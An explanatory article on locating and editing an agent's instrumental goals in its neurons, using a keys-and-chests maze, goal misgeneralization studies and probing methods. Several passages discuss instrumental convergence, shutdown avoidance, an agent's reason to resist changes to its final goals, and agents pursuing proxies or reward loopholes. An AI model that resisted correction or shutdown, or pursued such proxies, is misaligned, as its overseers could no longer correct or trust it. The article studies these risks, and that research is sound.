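# Can an AI agent's instrumental goals be located in its neurons and tuned?

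## What is an instrumental goal, and why look for it inside a network?

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps the agent get something else. A final goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake. For someone taking a train to visit a friend, buying a ticket is an instrumental goal, and they no longer want the ticket if the visit is cancelled. The distinction comes from philosophy, but it also applies to artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions in a game or some other environment. For example, a game-playing program may go after a key only because keys open chests.

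Many such agents run on neural networks, which learn their behaviour by trial and error rather than from a list of goals written by a programmer. If an agent goes after keys, it does so because training adjusted many numbers in its network in a way that produces key-seeking. It can be hard to tell from the agent's behaviour whether it seeks keys as a means, as an end or just out of habit. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, therefore ask whether particular neurons carry an instrumental goal, and whether editing those neurons changes what the agent goes after.

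### An agent in a maze

Suppose an agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by stepping onto it. A chest opens only if the agent steps onto it while holding at least one key, and opening it uses up one key. The designers give the agent a reward of 1 for each chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys.

A reward is a number that the environment returns after an action. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which an algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the agent so that it collects more reward on later attempts. The algorithm mainly adjusts the policy, the part of the agent that turns what it observes into probabilities of actions, such as 70% for a step left and 20% for a step up.

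A key earns nothing by itself, so the algorithm needs some way of crediting an action for rewards that arrive later. It works with the return, which adds up future rewards and counts the later ones for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the next step, R₂ is the reward after the step after that, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The value function estimates the average return from the present situation if the agent keeps to its current policy.

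Suppose the maze has one key, three steps away, and one chest, four steps beyond the key, and that γ is 0.9. An agent that takes the shortest route opens the chest on its seventh step, so the value at the start is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Once the agent has the key, the chest is four steps away and the value is 0.9³, or about 0.73, even though no reward has arrived yet. If the key then vanished from the inventory, the value would drop to 0, because the maze has no other key. The whole 0.73 depends on the key, which is what it means in reinforcement learning for the key to be valuable as a means. If the chest vanished instead, the value would be 0 with or without the key. With only one chest to open, a second key would be useless, and a five-step detour to fetch it would lower the value from 0.73 to 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

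As *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes, reinforcement-learning models commonly treat highly rewarding states as end goals and high-value states as subgoals. By that convention, an open chest is the end goal and a key in the inventory is a subgoal. But the convention describes the task, and a trained agent might do well at the task without computing anything that corresponds to these goals.

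In a tiny maze, the policy and the value function could be tables with one row per situation. Real games have far too many situations for that, so a neural network computes both. The policy part is often called the actor and the value part the critic, because the value estimates help the training algorithm calculate whether the policy's moves turned out better or worse than expected.

A neuron is a single number inside the network. The network computes it by multiplying earlier numbers by fixed factors, called weights, adding up the results and passing the sum through a simple function. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one move to the next. A neuron's value on a given input is its activation, which changes whenever the scene changes. Networks that process images arrange many of their neurons in channels. A channel is a grid of neurons that apply the same learned filter,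 each at a different position in the picture. If the filter matches the colour of keys, the channel's activations form a rough map of where the keys are.

Neurons often have more than one meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. One explanation it discusses is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, which causes some interference between features. So "the neuron for keys" may be a pattern spread over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other features.

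### Rewarded for chests, pursuing keys

The designers of the maze agent reward it for opening chests, but the agent may not pursue chests. Textbooks tend to describe the agent's objective as maximising reward, which is a fair description of the training procedure but may be false of the trained network. Reward changes the network's weights, strengthening the computations that led to it. Training can therefore reinforce the pursuit of anything that regularly accompanies reward as much as the pursuit of what the designers had in mind. If the chest is the only red object in every training maze, a network that heads for red things gets exactly as much reward as one that heads for chests.

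In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the designers trained on, from the behavioural objective, which is what the agent appears to optimise in new conditions. They compare the gap between the two to human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

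An agent that wants keys only as a means of opening chests stops collecting them when no chests are left, while an agent that wants keys as an end keeps collecting them. ("Wants" is shorthand here for a pattern of behaviour and whatever produces it, with no claim about experience.) When chests are plentiful, the two agents may behave alike, so we cannot tell them apart by their high reward in training. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues moved an agent from mazes with more chests than keys to mazes with more keys than chests, and it went out of its way to gather keys it had no use for.

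Psychologists have long used a similar test on animals, called reward devaluation. An experimenter makes an outcome lose its value, for example by moving the water in a maze to a new place, and watches whether the rat still runs to the old place. If the rat stops after little further training, the experimenter takes this as evidence of a goal, because the rat has combined what it wants with a new fact about the world. Habits don't combine with new knowledge in this way. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, say that this flexible combination of goals with knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

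In the maze, the test is to remove the chests, but either result is ambiguous. An agent that keeps collecting keys may have them as a final goal, or it may have a habit that persists without chests. An agent that stops may have registered that keys are no longer useful, or its network may produce aimless wandering in any maze without a chest. Testing more varied mazes would narrow down the explanations, but nobody can test them all, which is one reason to look inside the network.

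The distinction also affects how an agent should respond to correction. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) represents final goals as a utility function over final outcomes, and the agent ranks each available choice by the highest expected utility it could still reach afterward. Instrumental goals follow from the utility function and the situation rather than being represented separately, so they change when either does. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) adds that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more, but has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. A maze agent can't prevent such changes. For a much more capable system, new information could be enough to make it give up a goal it holds as a means, but not one it holds as an end.

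Bostrom is also a main source for the idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that the same few things, including resources and continued operation, would be useful for a very wide range of final goals. One formal version, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines critically, comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues. It represents shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself. Entering that state closes off every other option, so only a rather special reward function would make it the best choice. Under the model's assumptions, this supports a tendency to avoid shutdown, but the further claim that agents would amass resources at everyone else's expense rests on a conjecture. Tarsney finds some truth in the general idea of instrumental convergence but doubts how useful it is for prediction, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing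 something about its final goals. He expects it to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

None of this shows that any existing network seeks power. But the worry, as Tarsney describes it, depends on how hard it is to be confident before deployment that training has removed an unwanted tendency. That would be less hard if researchers could identify instrumental goals by looking inside a network. A simple task with keys and chests is an easy place to test whether they can.

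### What the network might contain

Suppose the maze agent reliably fetches a key and then opens a chest. At least three different arrangements could produce this.

The network might have an explicit goal variable, a set of activations that represents the current target (say, "the key in the upper left") and that the rest of the network uses to work out a route. The variable would represent a key before the agent has one, and a chest afterwards. If the network works this way, overwriting the variable with another location should make the agent walk there, and it should still get around walls as well as before. Removing the chests should change the variable itself.

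Or the network might have features that merely make objects attractive. One channel responds to keys and raises the probability of steps towards them, and another does the same for chests. Nothing in the network stands for "key now, chest later". Turning the key channel down would weaken the pull of keys, but there would be no place to write in an arbitrary destination. Pulls that simply add up can also give poor results where they conflict. Abel and Ho illustrate the general problem with a rat and some cheese. A rat with the goal of reaching a big cheese and a small blue one makes a detour to one side. If the small cheese is pink instead, the rat makes a detour to the other side. Averaging the two behaviours might send it straight to the big cheese, past both small ones, whereas a rat with the combined goal would collect all three. A network can reduce this problem by letting context control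 the pulls, for instance by making keys attractive only while the inventory is empty. Such an agent would behave much like one with a goal variable.

The agent may also have no goal in its activations, only reflexes stored in its weights. Training may have produced many responses such as "key to the left, passage open, step left". Every network stores its skills in its weights, but in this case the activations would represent only the scene and the next move. No activation would represent the goal of getting the key, so reducing the agent's tendency to seek keys would require changing the weights.

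Real networks may well mix these. The policy could run on reflexes while the value function estimates a key's worth well, and Langosco and colleagues found an agent whose policy and value function favoured different things. "The agent represents the key as a subgoal" might then be true of the value function but false of the policy, which chooses the agent's actions.

### Locating and tuning

Locating an instrumental goal means finding the activations or weights that carry it. Tuning it means changing them so that the agent favours one goal over another, such as chests over surplus keys, and can still find its way around the maze. Locating a goal does not guarantee that it can be tuned. For example, a neuron's activation could match the value of the nearest key exactly but feed only into the critic, which does not affect the agent's movements after training. Setting that neuron to zero would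 not stop the agent from walking to the key.

The same gap occurs in language models. *Representation Without Control* (2026) states that a variable can be easy to read from a model's activations and still have no causal connection to its outputs. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction in the activations separated real from invented items perfectly, scoring 1.0 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The direction that affected the model's tendency to refuse scored only about 0.7 on the same task. Rotating the detection direction closed part of the gap and raised one kind of refusal from 13% to 60%.

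A likely reason is that a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off activations, uses any pattern that helps it predict, including patterns that have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this by confining probes to the directions with the most influence on later computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering the model with the resulting directions worked substantially better. This is encouraging for tuning because it suggests that researchers can look for influential directions from the start and lose little detection accuracy.

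The inference is also unreliable in the other direction. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit at a suspected location does not show that the location was necessary, or that it was the best place to edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch started with 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads (units that carry information between words), which a probe had identified as the location of truthfulness. A standard edit made the model more truthful when applied to those heads, but had little effect when applied to randomly chosen ones. When they searched for the best possible edit to each set of heads, however, the random sets often did just as well. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were each enough to match retraining across the whole model, and the probe had not singled out any of the five. If an edit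 to one channel turns a maze agent away from keys, researchers still have to try equally well-optimised edits to other channels before they can conclude that key-seeking is located in that one.

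## How can an agent rewarded for opening chests come to collect keys?

Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests maze in 2019. He suggested training an agent in mazes with few keys and many chests. An agent that always headed for the next key would run into a chest on the way nearly every time, so it could earn a high reward without looking for chests. Barnett expected the trained agent to learn the simple objective of collecting as many keys as possible. In mazes with many keys and few chests, this agent would spend its time gathering keys and earn very little reward. To test his prediction, he suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that does the same for chests.

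For the surplus-key experiment, Langosco and colleagues built a version of this maze by modifying a game from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with program-generated levels. Their training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and their test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. At most half of those keys could be of any use, and fetching the others only delayed the reward. The top right corner of the screen displays the keys the agent is already carrying, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those, even though unopened chests remained in the maze.

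The agent's average reward was much lower in the test levels than in training, and the behaviour was consistent across several training runs. The evidence that the agent collected keys is a description of its behaviour, without a count of surplus keys.

### Why keys?

This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what it was trained for. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new levels. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves and fails in a new maze. There must also be a proxy, an objective that correlates with the intended one in training but not in the new conditions. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but the agent may still not learn the proxy. That depends on which objective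 is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm.

Keys are probably easier because they are a denser target than chests. Every chest opening uses up a key, so the agent must pick up at least as many keys as it opens chests, and it gets each key earlier. But training gives no reward for keys, so it isn't obvious why their density should help. A plausible explanation is that the critic's value estimates pass some of the credit back to the keys. Roughly speaking, the training algorithm scores each step like this:

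score = reward + γ × (value after the step) − (value before the step)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and, early in training, the critic estimates the value at 0.2 when the agent has no key and 0.6 when it has one. Stepping onto a key then scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.34. The algorithm makes that step more likely, even though no chest has opened yet.

The training levels always have enough chests for all the keys, so the agent never sees a surplus key. It has no reason to learn that a key is worth fetching only while there are enough chests left, because the simpler rule that keys are worth fetching works just as well in these levels.

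One remedy is to add training levels in which the simpler rule fails. Langosco and colleagues tried this in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, the agent learned to run to the end and generally ignored coins placed elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it.

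The keys maze seems to need more than that. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. Ordinary training produced agents that collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training levels also had 10 keys and 3 chests. These agents still did well on levels with few keys, so they had not simply failed to learn the game.

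Part of the reason is that rare failures barely lower the agent's average reward. Suppose the agent can earn between 0 and 1 on each level, and 1% of the training levels have surplus keys. Earning nothing on those levels lowers its average by at most 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If training can stop that far short of the best possible average, it can stop at an agent that pursues the proxy.

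Fetching surplus keys also reduces the agent's reward only slightly. Both teams set γ to 0.999, so a 50-step detour before the first chest reduces the discounted reward from each chest by only about 5%. The main risk of a long detour is running out of time, since an episode in the rebuilt maze lasts at most 128 steps. Picking up two or three keys before opening the first chest can even be the fastest approach, which makes the proxy hard to define exactly, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues note. They therefore measured how many keys the agents carried. The test levels have only three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably overcollecting.

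They also tried choosing the training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. If an agent wastes time on surplus keys, levels with many keys have high regret, so it trains on more of them. When a program calculated the best possible reward exactly, the most flexible version of this method worked at every nonzero share of surplus-key levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. When they instead estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own past results, the same version did worse in the keys maze than ordinary training. Agents rarely did well on the surplus-key levels by chance, so the estimates were unreliable.

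In all these experiments the reward was correct, because agents were rewarded only for opening chests. Agents can also get stuck on a means because the reward is wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. A learned model rewarded the agent for getting close to success, and it stayed on the top rung of the ladder indefinitely. That agent was doing what its reward encouraged, so the remedy, unlike for the keys agent, would be to correct the reward.

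### Two proxies in one agent

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's actor and critic separately. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then measured how strongly each pixel affected the estimate. The wall at the end of the level affected it at least as much as the coin did, although this test doesn't rule out some role for the coin.

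So the critic seemed to favour the end wall. If the actor had the same objective, it should stop there. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and continued right through it every time, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the end wall", and neither had learned to value the coin.

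The actor and the critic used the same image-processing layers, so the shared activations fed two different proxies. A researcher who looked for the agent's goal in the neurons that raise the value estimate would conclude that the goal is the wall, and wrongly predict that the agent stops there. Langosco and colleagues compared the two only in CoinRun, so we can't infer from it whether the keys agent's critic also overvalued surplus keys.

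*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that actors and critics need different information. It compared Procgen agents whose actor and critic had separate networks with agents whose actor and critic shared one. Relative to the shared network's activations, the separate critic's carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate actor's carried 20% less. The actor's activations carried more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's carried much less. But the actor's activations also carried 37% more information about value, so value information is not confined to the critic.

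### Agents and devices

Saying that the keys agent "pursues" keys is an interpretation of its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues make the idea more precise with a definition from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). A device is a system described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent is a system described by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device that follows Newton's laws than as an agent that wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the descriptions "heat when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

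To compare the two kinds of description, an observer lists possible goals and possible rules, and gives each a prior weight. The observer then works out how probable the observed path, τ, would be under each goal and takes the weighted average, p_agent(τ). Doing the same for the rules gives p_device(τ). If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

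Langosco and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization if the reward in the new environment is low but p_agent is higher than p_device on average. They tested this on artificial paths through a small grid. The probability that the path came from an agent was above 0.999 when the path led efficiently to the goal's old location, but only about 0.07 when it wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. In these cases, the formula distinguished a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

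The answer depends on the observer's lists and prior weights, and Langosco and colleagues say that useful priors over goals are generally hard to define. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in large environments. More fundamentally, the formula compares descriptions of behaviour, so it doesn't show what is inside the network. In the grid experiment, the devices could respond only to the square in front of them and their own last move. The list therefore left out a device that could see the whole maze and always stepped towards the nearest key, although it would move just like an agent with the goal of reaching keys. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is most simply described as having the goal of winning, even when it merely reacts to the board without any search.

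### What the behaviour leaves undecided

As with the test of removing the chests, the keys agent's detours could come from a final goal of having keys or from a habit of approaching any key it sees. A third possibility is that the agent treats keys as a means to chests but never learned to check how many chests are left. In that case, collecting keys is still an instrumental goal, but the agent misjudges how many keys it needs.

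The best clue is that the agent sometimes chased the keys shown in its inventory display. It already had those keys, so an agent that wanted more keys would gain nothing by chasing them, but an agent that approaches anything that looks like a key would chase them anyway. These episodes suggest a habit of approaching keys, but they are not conclusive, because an agent of either of the other kinds could have mistaken the pictures for more keys in the maze.

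Testing the agent in more mazes might not reveal its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behavioural experiments are guaranteed to identify a goal only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues the goal optimally and generalises perfectly. The keys agent may well violate both of these assumptions.

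An agent can also learn only partly when a means is useful. In a game described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collect apples for reward while monsters chase them, and can pick up shields for protection. Some agents were trained only on the first 25 steps of the game, when monsters are almost always present. Later in the game, when the monsters were often gone, these agents collected somewhat fewer shields, but still more than agents trained on longer episodes did. They had apparently learned part of the connection between shields and monsters.

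Language models can also pick up keys they don't need. Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When there were two equally short routes and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while an agent indifferent to keys might be expected to do so in about half. The model had not been trained in mazes where keys were scarce, so its tendency to pick them up must have another source, perhaps text in which keys usually matter or the prompt, which explained what keys do.

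The largest recent test of this kind concerns simpler goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, and let them choose between two objects in 276 different pairings. The choices were fairly coherent. A single score per object for each agent predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs left out when fitting the scores. Agents trained to reach one object and then retrained on another kept some preference for the first object's features, even those the second object lacked. If the same is true of keys, an agent that comes to value them early might keep collecting them after further training on something else.

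However, coherent choices don't show how the network makes them. An agent with a ranked set of goals would choose coherently, but so would a network in which each shape and colour attracts the agent by a fixed amount. And because every trained object in these mazes was a goal in itself, the experiment could not show whether an agent would stop pursuing a means to a goal once it was no longer useful.

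## How can a neuron for wanting keys be told from one for seeing them?

An agent that fetches keys has to detect them, so its network will contain neurons that respond to keys whatever its goals are. Finding such a neuron doesn't show that the agent wants keys, let alone that it wants them for opening chests. To show either, researchers need a criterion for when a neuron represents a goal, and tests that a neuron that only detects keys would fail.

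### What counts as representing a goal

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties that an internal state of a brain or network may have. The state may carry information about something, meaning that the two are statistically related. That information may be useful for the system's goals. It may be in a format that later stages can use, and those stages may actually use it, so that the state affects what the system does. Researchers in different fields require different combinations of these properties before they call a state a representation.

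The maze agent's input image shows where every key is, but as pixel colours, which take several layers of processing to interpret. A channel that maps the keys contains the same information in a usable form, but the rest of the network might still not use it.

Some philosophers think that carrying information is much of what it takes to represent something. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes this tradition, in which smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. On this view, a probe that reads a property off a network's activations is direct evidence of what the network represents. But the view makes representation very common, and Baker and colleagues note that a person's heart rate would represent their level of excitement. The view also makes errors hard to describe. The keys agent sometimes chased the keys in its inventory display,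 and a neuron that responded to those as well as to keys in the maze would carry accurate information about "a key in either place". To call its response to the inventory keys an error, we have to consider what the agent used the neuron for.

Harding's stricter criterion is that the system must use the information to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses this criterion and has a closely related condition, but argues against defining representation relative to a task because the resulting claims are less general. This matters little for a maze agent, which has only one task.

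A bigger problem for the use criterion is that key detectors satisfy it, since an agent uses its key detector to get to keys. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in frogs. Researchers have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and triggers its strikes at prey, but they still disagree about what the activity represents.

The best way to tell them apart is to ask how the network uses the neuron's activation. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptive representations, such as ice cream being cold, from evaluative ones, such as ice cream being good. They require an evaluative representation to predict what the model chooses, to change when the model's preference changes, and to alter the model's choices when researchers alter it. A key detector can meet the first and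 last requirements, but its activation should stay the same when the agent stops preferring keys, because the keys still look the same. If a neuron represents wanting keys as an instrumental goal, its activation should fall when keys stop being useful.

### One goal in many forms

Abel and Ho borrow the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. In reinforcement learning, they treat rewards and values as a goal's syntax, and the resulting preferences among policies as its semantics. If we double all of an agent's rewards, its preferences stay the same. So an activation of 2.0 is informative only when compared with activations in other situations.

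More drastic changes to the reward can also preserve its meaning. Suppose that instead of giving the agent 1 for each chest opened, the maze's designers give it 0.5 for each key collected and 0.5 for each chest opened, then take back 0.5 at the end for each unused key. An agent that collects five keys and opens three chests gets 2.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 3, as before. Without discounting, the total always equals the number of chests opened, so the best behaviour is the same under both schemes. Abel and Ho discuss a classic result on when such intermediate rewards are harmless. Roughly, any bonus for progress has to come with a matching penalty for losing that progress.

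Abel and Ho argue that the form of a goal matters even when behaviour is the same, because forms with the same meaning can differ in what they make easy. The goals of eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly equivalent, but the second is a better start for making a plan. The form also matters for editing a goal. Researchers have a quantity to turn down if the network computes the worth of a key separately, but not if it computes only the worth of whole routes. Keys may therefore be among an agent's goals even if a search finds no key neuron.

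### Is the goal in the network at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that measurements of goal-directedness show how well an observer's model fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system. One reason they give is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs towards some cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, so its surroundings partly determine its goal.

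They also argue that different systems can pursue the same goal in radically different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance.

However, this experiment compared weights across networks. Two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so the weight in the same position may play a different role in each. Researchers may still be able to work out how one particular network does its task, especially if they watch its activations.

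The other two arguments are harder to answer, and the best reply is to make more modest claims. For example, a researcher could claim that lowering a certain neuron's activity makes the agent ignore keys in certain mazes while it still finds its way to chests. People who disagree about what it means to want a key can still agree on whether this is true. More tests can also make the description of the goal more precise. Putting a yellow object that isn't a key in the maze would show whether the neuron responds to keys or to yellow things. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this sort of practical use, and ask researchers to state the assumptions behind their measures and use those measures only in appropriate settings.

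### Looking for candidates

The simplest way to find candidate neurons is to run the network on a maze and display each channel's grid of activations as a picture beside the maze. If a channel tracks keys, its picture has bright spots where the keys are. The researcher then moves a key to see whether the spot follows it, and replaces the key with another object of the same colour to see whether the spot remains.

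This works best when a network has a separate channel for each object, but it may not have one. The maze agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* had several targets in sequence and tended to reuse the same channels for different targets.

Since a network may have hundreds of channels, researchers also use correlations. They record a neuron's activation and the number of visible keys in many scenes, then calculate how closely the two rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. But many other things change along with the keys. For example, the number of keys in a maze falls as the episode goes on, so any neuron whose activation drifts slowly up or down will correlate with it.

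Neuroscientists have the same problem with neurons whose firing drifts during an experiment. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* reports a check for this, using recordings from 661 neurons in two macaques. The researchers matched the firing in one session with the events of a different session, so any relationship between the two would have had to come from drift. They found no significant relationship. With the maze agent, one could match the neuron's activations in one episode with the key counts from another. If the correlation remained, the neuron would probably be tracking the time since the episode began.

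### Probes and the input baseline

Some properties are readable only from several neurons together. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict the property:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Researchers fit the weights on some episodes and test the probe on others. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used such probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, one probe was trained to predict whether the agent would step onto it later in the episode and, if so, from which direction. The answer depends on the agent's future behaviour, so it reveals more about the agent's plans than the position of a box would. With 32 activations per square and five possible answers, the probe had only 160 weights, so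 it could compute little of the answer itself.

Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board, and these did far worse. Without this comparison, called the input baseline, a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a probe on the maze agent's activations predicts with 96% accuracy whether the agent will go for a key or a chest next, and a probe on the input gets 95%. The input probe can do this because the inventory is on the screen, and the agent nearly always goes for a key when its inventory is empty and for a chest otherwise. The 96% would then be little evidence that the network represents its current goal.

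The 96% is therefore almost no evidence about goals, because the probe could reach it by reading a copy of the inventory display that the network has passed along. The difference of one percentage point is only ten of the 1,000 test scenes, which could easily be chance. The same problem arose in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, where probes for the instrumental goals of an agent in a Minecraft-like game were accurate, but so were probes on its input.

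The input is hard to beat because the network computes its activations from it, so they can't contain any information about the maze that the input lacks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes this point about language models and concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can. But with a perfect probe, the input would always do at least as well as the activations, so we would learn nothing about the network by comparing them.

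Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that the relevant measure is how much information a probe of limited power can use. An encrypted document contains the same information as a readable copy, but a reader without the key can use only the copy. Similarly, if a linear probe does better on activations than on the input, the network has partly extracted the property. The baseline therefore has to use the same simple type of probe. If the agent has a memory, the baseline should also include earlier frames, since the activations may carry information from them.

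For language models, a simple probe trained on raw text would be too weak a baseline. Gilg and colleagues instead used a separate model to turn the text into numbers representing its content, and trained their baseline probe on those numbers.

Equal scores don't prove that a goal representation is absent, either. Suppose that the maze agent occasionally goes back for another key while it already has one, and that a certain neuron is active only then. A probe on this neuron alone would do badly, because the neuron is silent in all ordinary scenes. Subtracting the baseline score would give a negative number, although the neuron carries exactly what the baseline misses. Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the input to both probes:

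gain = accuracy(input and activations) − accuracy(input and zeros)

If the baseline's 5% error rate comes entirely from those return trips, the combined probe could reach nearly 100% accuracy, a gain of almost five points. When Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to a language model, they found that some grammatical information remained in much deeper layers than simple subtraction had suggested.

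### From a probe to a few neurons

An accurate probe may use thousands of neurons. To find the important ones, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, pruned a probe that predicts whether a language model will answer correctly. For each neuron, they added up the sizes of the weights connecting it to the probe. They removed the neurons with the smallest totals first, retesting the probe as they removed more. The probe still worked about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons.

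Pruning shows that a few neurons are enough for the probe, but others might be too. If ten neurons carry the same signal, the probe may rely on any of them, and training it again on other data could produce a different selection. The ranking also depends on the scale of the activations. A neuron with activations around 100 needs only a hundredth of the weight to affect the probe as much as one with activations around 1, so researchers should put all the neurons on the same scale before ranking them. Xu and colleagues are uncertain whether probes trained on different data would select the same neurons they found, and how many of those neurons simply have large activations.

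Superposition causes another difficulty, because a neuron that the probe relies on may help represent chests as well as keys. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a list of features and then tries to reconstruct the activations from the list. It has more features than there are neurons, but its training minimises

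reconstruction error + λ × (sum of feature activations)

The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Ideally, one feature stands for keys and another for chests. The researcher names each feature by looking at the scenes in which it is most active.

An alternative is to train networks with less superposition. Bereska and Gavves report that one attempt made more neurons interpretable but the others harder to interpret. Autoencoders work on networks trained in the ordinary way, and researchers using them don't have to decide in advance what to look for. But even a feature with a clear meaning may just detect keys, rather than represent wanting them, if it is active whenever there is a key.

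### Making keys useless

Researchers can separate wanting from seeing by comparing pairs of scenes that contain the same keys but differ in whether the agent has a use for them. They run the network on both scenes, subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the results over many pairs so that accidental differences cancel out.

The method finds whatever the pairs vary. Pairs with and without a key reveal key detectors. Pairs that show the same keys, with chests left in one maze and none in the other, reveal neurons that respond to the usefulness of keys. They also reveal chest detectors, so a third type of maze is needed, with chests but no keys. Here is a constructed example with the average activations of three neurons:

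| | Keys and chests | Keys, no chests | Chests, no keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Neuron B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Neuron C | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Neuron A's activity falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when the chests are gone, as we would expect if the agent wants keys as a means. Neuron C's activity shows the same fall, but it is just as high without keys, so neuron C is probably a chest detector. Neuron B's activity hardly changes when keys become useless. It may be a key detector, or it may reflect a final goal of having keys. Under either explanation, it would be active whenever there are keys, so only an intervention can decide between them.

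This comparison applies the devaluation test from animal learning to neurons instead of behaviour. In the original test, an animal usually learns to press a lever for food, then the experimenters make that food less desirable and count how often the animal presses.

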